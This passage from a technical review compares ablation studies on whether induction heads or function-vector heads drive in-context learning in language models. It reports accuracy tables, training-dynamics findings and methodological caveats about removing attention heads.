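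Their first tasks used labels without meaning, so that the model had to rely on the prompt. In one, "Foo" marked sequences such as "X H X H" and "Bar" marked random letters. In others, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The repeated-letter and two-label prompts in this table had ten examples, and the four-label prompts had 20:

| Accuracy (%) | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
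|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeated letters, InternLM | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels, InternLM | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels, Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels, InternLM | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

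Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so removing 3% of Llama's heads eliminated nearly all its ability to recognise repeated letters. The word-pair tasks required matching by category, because the two-label examples never included the exact words in the question.

On standard language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When they removed induction heads making up 1% of Llama's heads, this benefit shrank by 63.8% on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8% when they removed random heads. On film-review sentiment it shrank by 113%, so the model did worse with the examples than without them. On some datasets, such as one of hate speech, removing Llama's induction heads did not do clearly more damage than removing random ones.

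A further experiment left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama, blocking this pattern in 1% of heads did nearly as much damage as removing them, which links the damage to the induction pattern itself. In InternLM, blocking it did more damage than removing the heads, perhaps because a head that can't attend to its usual targets still writes misleading information into the residual stream.

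This is strong evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot learning in models of this size. But in all these tasks, the model chooses a label, and the right label normally appears in the examples. A head that finds a similar example and copies its label can solve them. Crosbie and Shutova also acknowledged that removing one mechanism can't show that it is the only one.

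### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Seven months later, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored heads for function vectors on 26 tasks and tested the effect of removing heads on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the results with those of removing heads at random.

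The first results partly agreed with the earlier study. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more, especially in larger models. However, heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated. The top 2% of heads by each score hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But in most models, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads.

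Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage, even when they spared the top induction heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally for few-shot learning, so that result would not have predicted what happened in the larger models.

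However, sparing the heads that score highly on both measures may leave intact the ones that best support the 2022 paper's claim. That paper proposed that some induction heads match and copy abstract features, and such heads could well score highly on both. The result is therefore strong evidence against literal copying as the main source of few-shot learning, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that induction heads drive it.

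By contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in models of 3 billion parameters. When they removed 9% of the heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing through the text.

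The score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which helps explain why it favours induction heads. Suppose that removing one set of heads adds 0.3 nats of loss at both positions, while removing another adds 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th. The first removal does more damage at both positions but leaves the score unchanged, while the second lowers it by 0.15. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, however, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for predicting later tokens.

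Kapl and colleagues also found that the balance between induction heads and function-vector heads depends on how a model gets its layers. They compared an ordinary model with one that grew from four layers by duplicating blocks of them and one that ran a block of layers twice. When they removed larger shares of heads, the second and third models relied more on induction heads for few-shot learning than the ordinary model did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot learning in all three models.

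### Does one kind of head become the other?

Yin and Steinhardt also traced individual heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads formed and kept rising afterwards.

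Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures. Models might use induction as a step towards learning a better mechanism and then abandon it, though this does not easily explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores might fall because they divide their attention between more functions. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance. Yin and Steinhardt favoured the first conjecture, but their evidence for it is correlational, like the coincidence in training that the 2022 paper relied on. They suggested testing it by removing induction heads during training.

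Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (originally titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*). They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way, and another with a method they called Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Hapax left the prediction of a token out of the training loss if that token had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. In the Harry Potter paragraph, the second "urs" after "D" would not count. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

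The abrupt phase change disappeared. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, but only one did in the Hapax model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, for which the group excluded the same number of tokens at random, did so 93.5% of the time, so the reduced training signal alone doesn't explain the difference.

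The group then tested both models on 34 tasks that don't involve extracting a word from the question or copying a passage, such as naming a country's capital. With five examples, average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the group excluded such prompts, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1% and Hapax's rose to 22.1%. On three sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, which suggests that most of its correct answers had come from copying labels.

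Şahin and colleagues showed that a model can learn many few-shot tasks without the usual phase change. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered. This weakens the stepping-stone conjecture but doesn't refute it, because some prefix matching remained. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, averaging about 6% on translation. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, although two more runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

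Under Hapax, the in-context learning score got worse over training instead of jumping. When the group counted only positions where copying couldn't help, the ordinary model's jump disappeared too, and the Hapax model did at least as well. The jump therefore evidently reflects copying. The exact score under Hapax is harder to interpret, because the method penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. At every position that counts towards the loss, the token that followed last time is the wrong answer, so the model learns to avoid repetition. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model pushed against the repeated token.

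### Copying words and copying meanings

The 2022 paper's broader claim was that the same circuits that copy tokens also complete patterns by resemblance, as in translation. Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Models often split a word into several tokens, so "waxwing" may become "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output just before the word begins makes the second token, "ax", more likely, the head is probably carrying information about the whole word. The researchers measured this by copying the head's output from a prompt that repeats the word into one that doesn't. To find heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

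The two tests found largely different heads. Token-copying heads attended to the next token, as in the original circuit, while concept-copying heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to store its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words to copy or convert, and replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with their averages on random documents. In Llama-2-7B, removing the concept heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect literal copying. Removing the token heads left it unable to copy nonsense but still able to do the other tasks. It could copy English words after either removal, since both kinds of head can do this. With 32 token heads removed, a model that was supposed to repeat a passage paraphrased it instead, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.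 The separation was less clear in Pythia and for words that consist of a single token.

In a second experiment, the researchers took the concept heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the function-vector heads' outputs instead changed the output language but not the meaning. So in translation, the concept heads supply the meaning and the function-vector heads supply the instruction. In both Llama models, though, the head with the highest concept score was also the top function-vector head.

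Olsson and colleagues were therefore right that large models have heads that copy by meaning, much as induction heads copy tokens, but most of these are not the heads that copy random tokens. The translating head they described had itself scored poorly on copying. Studies that pick heads by prefix matching on random tokens will therefore miss many of the concept heads, and so test a narrower claim than the 2022 paper made.

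*In-Context Algebra* (2025) examined transformers trained on algebra problems in which the symbols have no fixed meaning. The models learned both literal copying and a "fuzzy" kind that uses commutativity, the rule that the order of two elements doesn't matter. The paper still argues that reasoning from context is richer than copying.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement could come from how researchers remove a head. One can write the head's output on text $x$ as its average plus a deviation:

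$$o_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Setting a head's output to zero, as Bansal's group did, removes both its average $\mu_h$ and the deviation from that average, $\delta_h(x)$. Later layers have adapted to the constant $\mu_h$, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the information the head carries. Replacing the output with its average removes only $\delta_h(x)$, but the result depends on which texts one averages over. A function vector is itself an average over prompts for one task, so if a researcher averaged over those prompts, the head would still supply the task and would look unimportant. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with averages, zeros and the outputs of random heads, so the method of removal probably doesn't explain why they disagreed with Crosbie and Shutova. The choice of tasks and the correlation between scores are better explanations.

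Studies also differ in how they select heads to remove. Crosbie and Shutova rank heads across the whole model, whereas *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the top 2% in each layer. The per-layer rule spreads the removals evenly but can include heads from layers with no strong induction heads.

A test that removes only the most obvious induction heads may underestimate what induction contributes, because backup heads can compensate for the loss. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much a model's predictions improve when a block of random tokens repeats. Five heads identified by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of the improvement. Removing a larger group of heads, found from the weights alone, eliminated virtually all of it. The additional heads had almost no effect when removed one at a time. The pattern held in six models, from GPT-2 small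 to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

Olsson and colleagues had already warned that the effect of removing several heads together isn't necessarily the sum of the effects of removing each one. Removing a head can also disrupt later heads that depend on it, unless researchers freeze the attention patterns, as Olsson's group did.

For the same reason, a large drop doesn't entitle a component to a large share of the credit. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the top induction head from the smallest Pythia model lowered a measure of in-context copying by 1.41, but removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the measure by 2.16. Both components may be necessary, and then their apparent shares can add up to more than 100%. "Majority" is consequently a hard claim to establish by ablation, and the studies of larger models support its different forms unequally:

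| Study | Some contribution | Majority of the in-context learning score | Majority of few-shot learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Suggestive, from overlap | Not tested | Not tested |
| Todd and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Suggests a rival mechanism |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Yes | Not tested | Large effect when the answer is a label from the prompt; share unknown |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Yes | Partial support: larger effect than function-vector heads in most models | No: function-vector heads matter more |
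| Feucht and colleagues | Yes, for literal copying | Not tested | No for translation and synonyms, unless concept heads count as induction heads |
| Şahin and colleagues | Yes, for copying | Supports it: the jump reflects copying | No for tasks that need new answers |
| Kapl and colleagues | Yes | Partial support: larger effect than function-vector heads | No: function-vector heads matter more |
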